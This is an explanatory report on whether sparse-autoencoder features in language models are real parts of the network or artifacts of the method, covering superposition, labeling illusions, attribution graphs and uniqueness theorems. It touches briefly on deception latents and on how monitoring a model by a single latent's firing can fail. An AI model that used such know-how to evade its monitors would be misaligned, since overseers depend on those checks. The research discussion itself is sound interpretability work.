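# Are the features found inside neural networks real, or made by the tools that find them?

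## Features, sparse autoencoders and what is in dispute

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large collection of numbers, called weights. A training process, not an engineer, sets each weight by trial and correction, so the people who build a network often cannot say why it gives a particular answer. Interpretability is the branch of AI research that looks for explanations inside the network. One of its main strategies is to break the network's internal state into parts that each stand for something, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, Arabic script or deception. Researchers call these parts features, and since 2023 they have mostly searched for them with a second network, the sparse autoencoder (SAE). Some researchers hold that the features were in the network all along, while others hold that the SAE creates them. The disagreement matters in practice because some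 plans for making AI systems safe depend on watching for one particular feature.

### Activations, neurons and directions

A language model, the kind of network behind chat assistants, takes in text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It holds a list of numbers for each token, and each layer in turn reads the list and adds to its values. An activation is this list at one point in the computation, for one token. The list has 768 entries in BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, and thousands in recent models. A list of n numbers also describes a point in n-dimensional space, or an arrow from the origin to that point, and much of the field's vocabulary comes from this geometric picture.

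In some parts of a network, a fixed function acts on each entry of the list separately. A common one, ReLU, leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative numbers into zero. An entry in such a place is a neuron. In other places, such as the residual stream (the running list that the layers add to), nothing singles out the individual entries. An engineer could rotate all the residual stream's activations and build the reverse rotation into the weights that read them, and the model would behave identically even though the entries were different. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) therefore uses the word "neuron" only for entries that have a special role.

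A direction is a list of weights, one for each entry in an activation. The activation's strength along the direction is the sum of its entries, each multiplied by its weight. A neuron is the special case where one weight is one and the rest are zero. Directions that match no neuron can still mean something. Word embeddings, for example, are lists of numbers that stand for single words. Subtracting the list for "man" from the list for "king" and adding the list for "woman" gives roughly the list for "queen", as if one direction carried gender and another royalty.

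Neurons would be the most convenient parts to study, since the network's design already defines them, but many are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to things with no apparent connection. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) mentions a neuron in the image classifier Inception v1 that responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. It also reports a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

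The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. Elhage and colleagues trained a small network to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones, at right angles, and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, spread out like the corners of a pentagon. In that arrangement, each feature also slightly activates its neighbours, but this interference causes little error if features are rarely present together. Spaces with many dimensions have room for far more features, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

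A network can have polysemantic neurons without superposition, although superposition would make them inevitable. Bricken and colleagues give an example with a single on-off neuron and four equally common kinds of input, A to D, each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires for A alone, the network's average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires for both A and B, the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Training will therefore produce the polysemantic neuron even though nothing is in superposition. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), still classes superposition in large language models as a hypothesis.

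### How a sparse autoencoder works

If the hypothesis is right, an activation with 500 entries may be the sum of a few directions out of many thousands, and the task is to work out which ones. Without further assumptions, the task has no unique solution, because countless combinations of thousands of directions add up to the same 500 numbers. An SAE narrows the possibilities by assuming that only a few directions are present at a time.

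It handles an activation x in two steps. The encoder turns x into a longer list z, the sparse code, most of whose entries should be zero:

z = ReLU(Vx + c)

Here V is a table of learned weights and c a list of learned offsets. The decoder then tries to rebuild the activation from the code:

x̂ = Wz + b

Each column of W is a direction in the activation space. The reconstruction x̂ adds up these columns, each multiplied by its entry in z, together with a fixed offset b. One entry of the SAE, with its direction and its pattern of firing, is a latent, and the full set of latents is the dictionary. Training adjusts V, c, W and b, often over billions of activations, to make this quantity as small as possible on average:

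loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

The first term is the squared error, which is the sum of the squared differences between the entries of x and x̂. The second is the sparsity penalty, which is λ times the total amount of firing.

An invented example is small enough to check by hand. Let activations have two entries and the dictionary three latents, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), each of length one. Set b to zero and λ to 0.1, and let the encoder compute

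z₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), z₂ = ReLU(x₂ − 2x₁), z₃ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 2).

For the activation (3, 4), the three sums are −1, −2 and 5, so the code is (0, 0, 5). The decoder returns 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4), which matches the activation exactly, so the loss is just the penalty, 0.5. For the activation (4, 3), the sums are 1, −5 and 5, so the code is (1, 0, 5). The decoder returns (1, 0) + (3, 4) = (4, 4), which is off by one in the second entry. The squared error is 1 and the penalty is 0.6, so the loss is 1.6. Further training would adjust the weights to reduce this loss.

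The activation (3, 4) has a second exact decomposition. The code (3, 4, 0) rebuilds it from latents 1 and 2, at a penalty of 0.7. Both decompositions have zero squared error, so only the penalty separates them, and it is lower for one diagonal part than for two parts along the axes. The loss contains no term for whether the network itself treats (3, 4) as one thing or as two.

As Barez and colleagues explain, designers usually fix the columns of W at length one so that training can't reduce the penalty just by lengthening them. Without this constraint, latent 3 could take the direction (6, 8), fire at 0.5, and give the same reconstruction with a tenth of the penalty. Some later designs drop the penalty altogether. A top-k SAE, for instance, keeps the k largest entries of the code and sets the others to zero.

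In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied the method to the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic, using dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. On average, fewer than 300 latents fired on each token. The reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained. In the largest dictionary, roughly 65% of the latents were dead, meaning they did not fire once in a sample of 10 million tokens.

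These figures don't show whether the latents match anything in the network. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) state the method's premise that if a dictionary rebuilds activations well from a few latents, its directions will line up with the network's true features. Bricken and colleagues had a related worry when choosing their algorithm, which was that more powerful methods of dictionary learning might recover structure the network itself cannot read. They chose an SAE because it resembles one of the network's own layers and so should have about the same power.

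### From a latent to a label

Training gives each latent an index number but no label. To find out what a latent stands for, researchers run the model over a large body of text, record how strongly the latent fires on each token, and read the passages where it fires most. The best-known latent in Claude 3 Sonnet is number 31,164,353 in the largest dictionary. The examples that Templeton and colleagues show from its top 20 all mention the Golden Gate Bridge, which became its label. Because there are millions of latents, researchers use language models to read the passages. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) describes the standard pipeline, in which one model writes a description from the activating passages and another uses that description to predict how the latent will respond to new text.

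The passages that activate a latent most strongly are a small and unrepresentative sample. Templeton and colleagues report that at weaker activations, the Golden Gate latent also fires on similar bridges, other monuments and tourist attractions. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* argues that most of the latent's activations have nothing to do with the bridge and that its name gives a false sense of security. Bricken and colleagues measured a similar spread in their "Arabic script" latent. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the tokens in their data and 81% of the tokens on which the latent fires. That share is 98% where the latent fires strongly but only 25% where it barely fires. The latent also misses some Arabic, including several instances of the prefix "al-", where a different latent fires instead.

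The choice of text matters as much as the cut-off. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked at the sentences that most activate neuron 221 in BERT's last layer. The top sentences from a set of Quora questions were about the meanings of songs. Those from Wikipedia described events and opened with a date, and those from a collection of novels had characters taking out documents, business cards and walkie-talkies. Each group on its own would have supported a confident label. Two annotators also judged batches of ten sentences without knowing whether a batch held top-ranked or randomly drawn sentences. Both saw a pattern in 80% of the batches for neurons, 82% of those for random directions, and 14% of the batches of random sentences.

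Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion to the geometry of the activations. Sentences on similar subjects lie close together, so the far end of almost any direction holds a cluster of similar sentences. Each dataset also occupies its own region of the space, so a new dataset produces a new cluster. Their experiment predates SAEs for language models and covers only neurons and plain directions, but the same reasoning applies to any label based only on top-ranked text.

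Published labels for latents are sometimes wrong. *SAEExplainer* (2026) reports a latent that an automated method had described as responding to third-person singular verbs. Sentences written to fit that description failed to activate it, but the word "Hates" in film titles did. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) review 138 studies and rate a label as weakly supported if it rests only on selected activating examples. They want a label to predict when the latent will and won't fire on unseen text, and preferably also on near misses chosen to expose the label's errors.

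### What the word "feature" refers to

Researchers use the word "feature" for several different things. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, list single neurons, directions in activation space, the dictionary entries of an SAE, and the nodes of a circuit (a part of the network that accounts for some behaviour). These uses overlap. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) builds circuits from SAE latents, calls these circuits "feature circuits", and notes that researchers commonly interpret latents as features the model uses.

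Definitions of a feature also differ. Elhage and colleagues considered three. The first, any function of the input, would admit "cat plus car" as readily as "cat". The second, a property that people understand, would exclude anything a network has discovered but people have not, such as an unknown chemical regularity in a model of protein folding. They provisionally chose the third, a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron, and conceded that this was slightly circular. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review that calls the notion "central yet elusive", defines features as the units that no analysis can separate into simpler factors. Barez and colleagues require a geometric structure in the activations that both predicts a concept and has a causal bearing on it. Joshi and colleagues count any subspace as a feature and treat whether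 it means anything as an empirical question. The same latent could therefore be a feature under some of these definitions and not under others.

Researchers who work with SAEs also disagree on whether to call a latent a feature. *Position* (2025), which recommends SAEs for discovering unknown concepts, defines a feature as the activation of one latent and uses the terms interchangeably. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) uses "latent" for what the SAE learns and "feature" for what belongs to the data, and *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) reserves "feature" for what the model operates on. The following sections also distinguish the two terms. A latent is one entry of a trained SAE, and a feature is a property or variable that the network itself represents and uses as a unit. The question is whether such units exist and, if so, which ones. A deception latent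 in a given SAE certainly exists, but calling it the network's deception feature assumes an answer to that question.

### Four things that "this feature is real" can mean

Someone who says that a latent has found a real feature may be making any of four claims, and different observations bear on each.

| Claim | Observations that would support it | Observations that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
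| The direction carries information | Strength along the direction predicts some property of text that played no part in choosing it | The prediction fails on new text |
| The network uses it | Removing or strengthening it changes the output in the expected way, and more than a random direction of equal size does | The output stays the same without it, and no backup route explains why |
| It is a unit and not an arbitrary slice | SAEs with other random starting points and dictionary sizes, and quite different methods, return it with the same boundaries | It splits, merges or disappears when the settings change |
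| The label says what it is | The label predicts where the latent fires and where it does not, near misses included | The latent does not fire on text that fits the label, or fires on text that does not |

A network's activations can contain information that the network doesn't use. Joshi and colleagues report that a simple classifier can identify a word's part of speech from BERT's activations with over 97% accuracy. Yet when other researchers erased the information that such classifiers rely on, BERT predicted words almost as well as before. A latent might likewise reflect regularities in the training text that the network doesn't use, because an SAE is trained only on activations. Bricken and colleagues raised this possibility and tested it on their Arabic latent. When they set the latent to zero and ran the rest of the model, its predictions of Arabic characters got worse. This is some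 evidence that the model uses the information in the latent, because the SAE had no access to the model's outputs during training.

A successful intervention still leaves open whether a direction is one of the network's own units or a mixture of them. If a network uses one direction for cats and another for cars, the direction halfway between them carries information about both, and pushing along it will change the output in ways that make sense for both. This halfway direction passes the first two tests, even though it is a mixture. A similar problem arises with Claude 3 Sonnet, where the dictionary of 34 million latents has one for the Golden Gate Bridge, and the dictionary of 1 million has one for popular tourist attractions that also fires on the bridge. Both latents have intelligible labels, but the network might represent the bridge, tourist attractions, both at different levels, or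 something that neither dictionary has isolated. Reading more passages will not settle which. Better evidence comes from agreement among methods that are unlikely to share an error, which philosophers of science call robustness.

A latent can be a good unit even if its label is wrong, which may be true of the one that fires on "Hates" in film titles. Subtler labeling mistakes matter more for safety. Templeton and colleagues found latents for lying and deception in Claude 3 Sonnet but warned against reading much into their existence, because knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different things. A latent that fires on stories about liars may fit the label "deception" on every passage anyone checks without indicating whether the model is deceiving its user.

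### Kinds, artifacts, realism and instrumentalism

Philosophers of science have long argued about similar questions for atoms, species and diseases, and this report uses four of their terms. A natural kind is a grouping that reflects structure in the things themselves and so supports predictions about new cases. Gold is the standard example, because a chemist can learn a great deal about other gold from one sample, whereas knowing that an object weighs over a kilogram lets you predict little else about it. One influential account, the homeostatic property cluster, adds a mechanism that keeps the shared properties together. An artifact is an apparent finding produced by the instrument or procedure, such as a mark that appears in every photograph of the sky because the lens is scratched.

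Realists about features hold that the best-supported ones are parts of the network and exist whether or not anyone has trained an SAE. Instrumentalists treat features as tools for predicting and steering the network, and judge them by how well they work. They hold only that a latent's usefulness is no reason to believe anything further about the network's insides, so they need not think that latents are artifacts.

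Bricken and colleagues asked in 2023 whether models are "in some fundamental sense" composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact. They said they were agnostic, but added that the recurrence of similar latents in a second model pointed to something beyond the individual network. Joshi and colleagues raised the same question about a deception feature. The realist standard requires the feature to correspond to something the model computes with, while the instrumentalist standard requires only that interventions on it reliably have the desired effect. They judged that much interpretability research implicitly claims to have met the realist standard on evidence that meets only the instrumentalist one.

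## The case that dictionary features are real parts of the network

The realist case is older than SAEs and began with image classifiers. Based on thousands of hours that researchers at OpenAI had spent studying individual neurons, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) claimed in *Zoom In* that features are the fundamental units of neural networks and correspond to directions, that weights connect these features into circuits, and that similar features and circuits form in different networks. They called these three claims speculative and compared them to three that Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839, two of which survive in modern biology while the third was badly wrong.

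One of their main examples was a family of neurons in Inception v1 that respond to curves, each at its own angle. Images generated to excite one of these neurons show curves, and so do the photographs and synthetic drawings that excite it. If someone gradually rotates a photograph, one neuron stops firing and the next in the family starts. The weights also support this reading. The incoming weights combine shorter pieces into a long curve, and the later neurons that use the curve detectors respond to things like circles and spirals. The researchers also set the weights by hand to carry out the same procedure, and the result behaved much like the original. Together, these findings are far stronger evidence than a label based on top-ranked examples, because they cover both how the network builds the unit and how it then uses it.

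These units were neurons, however, so no separate tool could have created them. A car detector showed how a feature can instead become a direction across several neurons, which a tool has to find. In one layer of Inception v1, a single neuron detects cars by responding to windows above wheels. The next layer spreads this information over several neurons that mostly detect dogs. Later layers can still tell the two apart as long as cars and dogs rarely appear together. Olah and colleagues called this superposition. They had weaker evidence for the third claim. They had seen curve detectors in four families of vision model but called the evidence anecdotal, and they noted that a detector of fur and a detector of dogs' bodies could fire together without being the same feature.

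### Why a sparse dictionary should find features

Elhage and colleagues gave a reason to expect networks to represent features as directions. Each layer computes weighted sums of its inputs, so a neuron can read a feature in one step if the feature lies along a direction. Most other formats would take several layers to decode.

They tested the rest of the theory on networks small enough to check completely. The network that produced the pentagon described earlier computes

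h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Here x lists the strengths of the features, h is a shorter list that encodes them all, and x′ is the network's reconstruction of x. Each strength is zero with a fixed probability and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. Column i of W is the direction that represents feature i. Because the researchers generate x themselves, they know what the features are and can confirm directly from W that the network stores them in superposition.

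A second experiment showed that a network can also compute with features in superposition. The task was to output the absolute value of each of 100 features using 40 neurons. The obvious method uses two neurons per feature, one for positive values and one for negative, so 40 neurons can handle only 20 features. When the features were sparse enough, the trained network handled more than 20 by using each neuron for several features.

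If large networks work the same way, a sparse dictionary may be able to recover their features. *Toy Models of Superposition* suggested looking for such a dictionary as one way forward, and *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) tried this with SAEs.

The pentagon shows why this could work. When each of the five features is absent 90% of the time, about 80% of the inputs that contain any feature contain exactly one. Most activations therefore lie on five rays from the origin. A dictionary with one direction along each ray rebuilds an activation of length 1 with one latent firing at 1. If you turn the dictionary by 36 degrees, so each direction falls midway between two rays, the same activation needs two latents firing at about 0.62 each, or 1.24 in total. The sparsity penalty therefore favours the network's own directions, even though the SAE has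 access only to the activations.

The same example shows when recovery fails. Suppose two features that are not neighbours on the pentagon are both present at strength 1. Their directions add up to an activation of length 0.62 in exactly the direction of the feature between them. The middle feature alone, at strength 0.62, would produce the same activation. The argument holds only if such coincidences are rare and real networks resemble the toy ones, which had sparse, independent features because the researchers built the data that way. Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was very unclear what would generalise.

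### What the first large dictionaries contained

Bricken and colleagues tried the method on a language model with one layer and 512 neurons. They trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents and studied one with 4,096 most closely. One author scored a sample of latents and neurons for interpretability without knowing which was which. The sample covered the whole range of firing strengths. On a scale where anything above 8 counted as quite interpretable, the median score was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons.

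Some latents picked out distinctions that nobody had looked for. Base64 is a way of writing computer data as strings of letters and digits. The smallest dictionary had one latent for it, and the 4,096-latent dictionary had three. One preferred letters and another preferred digits, but the third seemed to follow no rule until the researchers noticed that the strings it fired on decoded into ordinary text. The next dictionary up, with 16,384 latents, had many more for base64. The researchers conjectured that there is an ideal set of "true features" that an unlimited dictionary would return, and that smaller dictionaries give a coarser summary of it. This conjecture is close to the strongest form of realism, but it concerns a limit that no experiment has reached.

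As a control, the researchers also shuffled the trained model's weights at random and trained a dictionary on the result. Many of its latents fired on a single token, such as "span" or "file", and the researchers could make little sense of the others. They concluded that the original latents reflected something the model had learned and not just the statistics of the text. When they replaced the layer's activations in the intact model with the SAE's reconstructions, 79% of the layer's contribution to predicting text survived, and 94.5% survived with their largest dictionary.

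A one-layer model might have been a special case, so the results from Claude 3 Sonnet are stronger evidence. Templeton and colleagues gave the model the opening sentence of the Wikipedia article on the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages, including Japanese, Russian and Greek, with any English in brackets removed. In every language they show, the Golden Gate latent had the highest average activation of any latent. It also fired on pictures of the bridge, although they had trained the SAE only on text. A latent that tracked particular strings of characters would do neither. The model's activations for these different inputs must already have something in common, and the SAE found a direction that captures it.

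Another latent responded to errors in code. It fired on a misspelled variable name in three programming languages, but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence. It also fired on division by zero and on invalid inputs to functions. When the researchers forced it to a high value on correct code, the model produced an error message. When they forced it to a strongly negative value on faulty code, the model gave the output the code would have produced without the bug.

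Templeton and colleagues make clear that these are selected examples. They compared 100 random latents with 100 random neurons and found the latents more interpretable on average, but said they had no rigorous way to check whether latents faithfully capture the model's computations. Their study and Bricken's are now early work in the field. Since 2024, researchers have put more effort into tracing how latents interact than into collecting them, and in 2026 some argued that the early comparisons had underrated neurons.

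### The inference to the best explanation

Realists about dictionary features use an inference to the best explanation, which means accepting a hypothesis because it accounts for the evidence better than its rivals do. A 2022 theory held that networks store sparse features as overlapping directions, which implied that a sparse dictionary should find interpretable directions where neurons had been hard to interpret. A year later, two groups working independently trained such dictionaries on language models and found interpretable directions. Realists argue that this success would be a strange coincidence if networks contained no such features.

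The strength of this argument depends on whether realism explains the evidence better than the alternatives do. People see patterns in almost anything, as the experiment on BERT showed, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the blind rater saw far fewer patterns in neurons than in latents. A more serious alternative is that latents reflect regularities in the training text that the network doesn't use. Latents would be interpretable in that case too, so finding interpretable latents does not favour realism over this alternative.

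Some evidence favours realism because it would not be expected if latents merely summarised the training text. The shuffled-weight control is an example, though it relies on a few researchers' judgment of latents from a very small model. The latents' effects on output are better evidence, as they were for the Arabic latent. If the code-error latent only summarised the training text, there would be no particular reason to expect the model to ignore a bug when the latent is set to a negative value. The same is true of the Golden Gate latent, which made the model describe itself as the bridge when researchers set the latent to ten times its usual maximum.

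This evidence supports two of the four earlier claims, that the directions carry information and that the network uses it. It gives much weaker support to the claim that a latent is a unit. Base64 latents could have sensible effects on the output whether there are one, three, or many of them, so those effects are no reason to prefer one division over another.

### From Dallas to Austin

If features are real parts of a network, they should also combine in its computations, as the 2020 claim about circuits implies. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) developed a way to look for such combinations. They replace some of a model's layers with a stand-in called a cross-layer transcoder, which resembles an SAE but predicts what the original layers would have computed from an activation instead of rebuilding that activation. For a single prompt, they then calculate how much each active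 latent contributes to later latents and to the answer. The result is an attribution graph, a diagram with latents as points and contributions as arrows. Because the graph describes the stand-in, the researchers treat it as a hypothesis and test it by altering activations in the original model.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. Their first example is the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". A model could do this by memorising a link between Dallas and Austin, or it could first work out the state. The graph contained an intermediate step for Texas. When the researchers replaced Texas with California at that step, the model answered "Sacramento". This is hard to explain by memorisation alone, and it suggests that later layers treat the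 state as a variable.

Others have since found the same step. *ADAG* (2026) sorts the parts of an attribution graph into clusters and labels them automatically. Changing a cluster labelled "Dallas Texas" lowered the probability of "Austin" to 52.7% and raised that of "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. Changing one labelled "capital city first token" made the model answer "Texas", as if it had stopped after the first step. *MicroLens* (2026) studies Gemma-3-4B, a small open model from Google, with lenses, which are tools that translate activations into words. On 25 American cities for which the model names the state capital correctly, one lens showed the state before the capital 92% of the time. Swapping the state at the city's token changed the answer to the new state's capital. By layer 25 of 34, the final token also held a copy of the state, but swapping that copy left the answer at "Austin", so the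 model was using only the copy at the city's token.

Attribution graphs can also mislead. *Cross-Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits* tests this kind of transcoder on a toy network whose workings are known. The transcoder could replace a computation of several steps with a sum of one-step computations that gave the same output, and the sparsity penalty favored this replacement. This kind of error would hide an intermediate step, not invent one, so it does not undermine the Texas result. But a network may have an intermediate step even when its graph shows none.

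The Dallas experiments are probably the best single argument that something in a language model is real, namely a variable for the U.S. state. That variable may not correspond to any one latent. *ADAG*, for instance, had to group components before it found anything to label "Dallas Texas".

### The weak and the strong hypothesis

The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that networks represent features as directions. *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, an essay by a researcher at Google DeepMind, separates two versions of it. In the weak version, networks use directions to represent some or many of their features, and in the strong version, all or nearly all of them. The researcher calls the weak version well supported and the strong one much more speculative.

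The evidence above fits that verdict. Enough latents that survive testing can establish that some features are directions, but not that nearly all are, especially since an SAE can only return directions. If a network also stored information in some other format, the SAE would either approximate it with several latents or leave it in the reconstruction error. In Claude 3 Sonnet, that error was as much as 35% of the variance.

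The essay also questions whether everything a network can do requires a feature. A chess program may always move its knights legally even if no component represents the rule, because the rule is implicit in many small operations. A realist can accept this and still hold that the network has a direction for Texas. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) describes ongoing attempts to state the linear representation hypothesis formally and test its implications.

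What features can be used for depends on which version of the hypothesis is true. Elhage and colleagues hoped that a complete list of a model's features would help show that the model will never deliberately deceive anyone. That would require something close to the strong hypothesis, as well as a dictionary that misses no features. Monitoring a single feature requires only that the weak hypothesis holds for that feature and that the latent being monitored is the right one.

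## The case that dictionary features are made by the tool

Critics of dictionary features object to treating the dictionary's way of dividing up an activation as the network's own. They can still accept much of the realist's evidence, including that a latent's direction carries information and that changing the latent changes the output.

### Many dictionaries can fit the same activations

An SAE receives only activations, and training has to determine both the directions and how strongly each one is present. This problem usually has many solutions. In the worked example earlier, the activation (3, 4) had two exact decompositions, and only the sparsity penalty separated them. Papers on SAEs therefore must also assume that the dictionary matches the network's own directions. In *Position*, Lin and Liu (2026) looked for statements of such assumptions in ten interpretability papers, including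 the two by Bricken, Templeton and their colleagues, and found that none had a section setting them out.

Mathematicians have worked out conditions under which a sparse dictionary is unique. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, suppose that every data point is exactly

x = Aa

where the columns of A are m directions and the code a has at most k non-zero entries. Their main requirement, the spark condition, is that two different codes of this kind never produce the same x. This is equivalent to requiring that in any set of 2k directions, none is a combination of the others. If the condition holds, and the data include enough examples of every combination of k directions, then any other dictionary of the same size that rebuilds the data exactly from k latents must be A itself, apart from the order and scale of its columns.

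The pentagon from the toy model meets the spark condition if only one feature is present at a time, because no two of its five directions lie on the same line. It fails if two features can be present together, because two directions can then combine to give a third, as in the earlier example.

Language models are unlikely to meet these requirements. The theorem assumes exact reconstruction. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) cites a proof that a top-k SAE with zero error would satisfy the spark condition, but SAEs trained on language models do not reach zero error. Nobody knows how many features a language model has or how many are present at once, so the right m and k are unknown. The theorem also requires a lot of data. Even a small dictionary by current standards, with 4,096 directions and 40 present at a time, has more than 10⁹⁶ combinations, and one version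 of the guarantee requires 41 examples of each. Fewer might be enough in practice, but some combinations never occur in any text, such as one that includes "labrador" but not "dog".

Such gaps leave the directions undetermined. Suppose a network has a direction d for dogs and another, l, for labradors, and that a labrador produces the activation d + l. A dictionary containing d and l − 0.5d can rebuild the same activation, because 1.5d + (l − 0.5d) = d + l. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) note in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* that both latents still fire on the same inputs after such a change. Reading the passages where the labrador latent fires therefore can't show which version the SAE learned, although steering with the two versions would push the network in different directions.

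Peng and colleagues nevertheless argue that the features are real. They assume that a network's activations are built from sparse features, which they call atomic. They show that if these features occur in every combination and their strengths vary freely, no other exact dictionary can use fewer latents per activation, and any smaller one needs at least twice as many on some inputs. They also prove that, under similar conditions, a dictionary too small to hold every feature should still recover the most common ones. Two dictionaries could therefore differ because each is incomplete, without either being wrong.

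As the theory predicts, dictionaries of different sizes overlapped. About 70% of the latents in 4,096-latent dictionaries had a match in every larger dictionary, up to 131,072 latents. But two latents counted as a match even if their directions differed by up to about 45 degrees, and the researchers tested embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single list of numbers, rather than models that generate text. For language-model activations, a 2025 paper by Song, Muhamed and colleagues, also titled *Position*, reports an average agreement of 0.80 between separately trained top-k SAEs, where 1 would be perfect.

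Even SAEs that learn the same dictionary can produce different codes. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that for some dictionaries, every encoder has an equally accurate alternative that turns on different latents for some inputs. This matters for anyone who monitors a model by checking whether a particular latent fires. They also prove that two SAEs will nearly agree on both directions and codes if their reconstruction error is low, their latents occur in varied combinations and strengths, and the directions that occur together are close to perpendicular. Lower error alone did not bring agreement in tests on Pythia-160M, a small open language model, where the design with the lowest reconstruction error had the least overlap between runs in the latents that fired.

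Nelson and colleagues argue that if two SAEs uncover different mechanisms, they "surely cannot both be correct". But both could be correct if each has found a different part of a long list of features. The argument holds if the SAEs divide the same activation in incompatible ways and both divisions are taken to be the network's own. Since different SAEs can reconstruct the same activations accurately, accurate reconstruction is poor evidence for any particular division, but this does not show that every division is arbitrary.

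### What each design can find

Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) show in *Projecting Assumptions* that the encoder adds assumptions beyond those in the loss. In a standard SAE, a latent fires when a weighted sum of the activation's entries passes a threshold, which means it fires everywhere on one side of a flat boundary. The same is true of the JumpReLU SAE, a variant that also sets weak firing to zero. Neither design can give a concept its own latent unless a flat boundary separates that concept from everything else. In a top-k SAE, only the k strongest latents fire, so the regions where each one fires are more flexible and depend mostly on the activation's direction. But every activation gets the same number of latents, whether it is simple or complicated.

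The researchers tested these limits on artificial data in which clusters of points stood for concepts. In a two-dimensional test, a straight line could separate some clusters from the rest but not others. They scored each latent with F1, a measure that reaches 1 only if the latent fires on every point in a cluster and on nothing else. The standard and JumpReLU designs scored 1 on a cluster that a line could separate and no more than 0.5 on one that it could not. Another test used five clusters that varied in 6 to 126 dimensions. The top-k SAE explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when k was larger than the cluster's number of dimensions.

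Hindupur and colleagues then built an SAE called SpaDE, whose latents respond to an activation's distance from learned reference points. It scored 1 on both kinds of cluster in the first test. On activations from DINOv2, a vision model, it had the most specific latents for all ten image classes they examined, including perfectly specific ones for French horns and gas pumps. SpaDE has assumptions too, since it works best when distance separates the concepts, and its latents can become too specialised. The researchers don't claim it is the best design for every purpose.

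A realist can answer that missing a concept is different from inventing one, just as a microscope that can't resolve viruses can still show bacteria reliably. That accounts for part of the evidence, but some latents in these tests fired on several clusters at once because the encoder could not separate them. In a real network, someone might give such a latent a broad label and mistake it for a general concept. The tests also use clusters and image classes that the researchers chose, so they show that designs differ in which human categories they can recover, but not whether those categories are the network's own units.

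The loss can also distort a concept that an SAE does find. Suppose most dogs produce the activation (1, 0) and labradors produce (1, 1). A dictionary with a dog latent along (1, 0) and a labrador latent along (0, 1) rebuilds a labrador by firing both at 1, for a total activation of 2. If the second latent instead points along (0.71, 0.71), it can rebuild a labrador by itself, firing at 1.41. The reconstruction is equally good and the penalty is smaller, so training favours a "dog" latent that doesn't fire on labradors. Researchers call this feature absorption and have found it in real SAEs, including in a latent for words starting with S that does not fire on "short". Absorption may also explain why the Arabic latent described earlier missed the prefix "al-".

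*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) proves a general version of this result. In an optimal dictionary under the standard loss, no latent fires only when another latent is also firing. A standard SAE will therefore break up a hierarchy such as dogs and labradors whether or not the network represents it as one, so the absence of hierarchies in a dictionary is not evidence about the network.

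Other designs can recover hierarchies. With top-k SAEs, which have no sparsity penalty, Peng and colleagues found more than 114,000 pairs of broader and narrower latents in one dictionary, with chains such as food, potatoes and hash browns. For a realist, this shows that absorption is a correctable fault of one loss function. It also supports the critics' point, because whether the dictionary contained a hierarchy depended on the tool.

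### Structure in the text or in the network

Even if every SAE found the same dictionary, it might describe the text a network processes rather than how the network works, because SAEs learn from activations, which reflect both. A thought experiment from an online debate about SAEs separates the two with a network that draws animals on request. Its first thirty layers work out what the user wants and summarise it in fifty variables, such as furriness, size and length of tail. The next thirty layers draw the animal from these variables. Nothing in the second half stands for giraffes as such. If someone set the fifty variables to suitable values, the network would draw a unicorn, even if its training data had contained none.

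An SAE trained on the second half would tend to learn latents for "giraffe" and "elephant" rather than for the fifty variables. The animals are sparse because each request mentions only one or two, whereas every drawing uses most of the variables. A larger dictionary might add "fat giraffe". These latents would have clear labels, and the giraffe latent would even pass a steering test, because pushing along it would set the fifty variables to a giraffe's values and the network would draw one. The latent would still be a poor guide to how the network draws.

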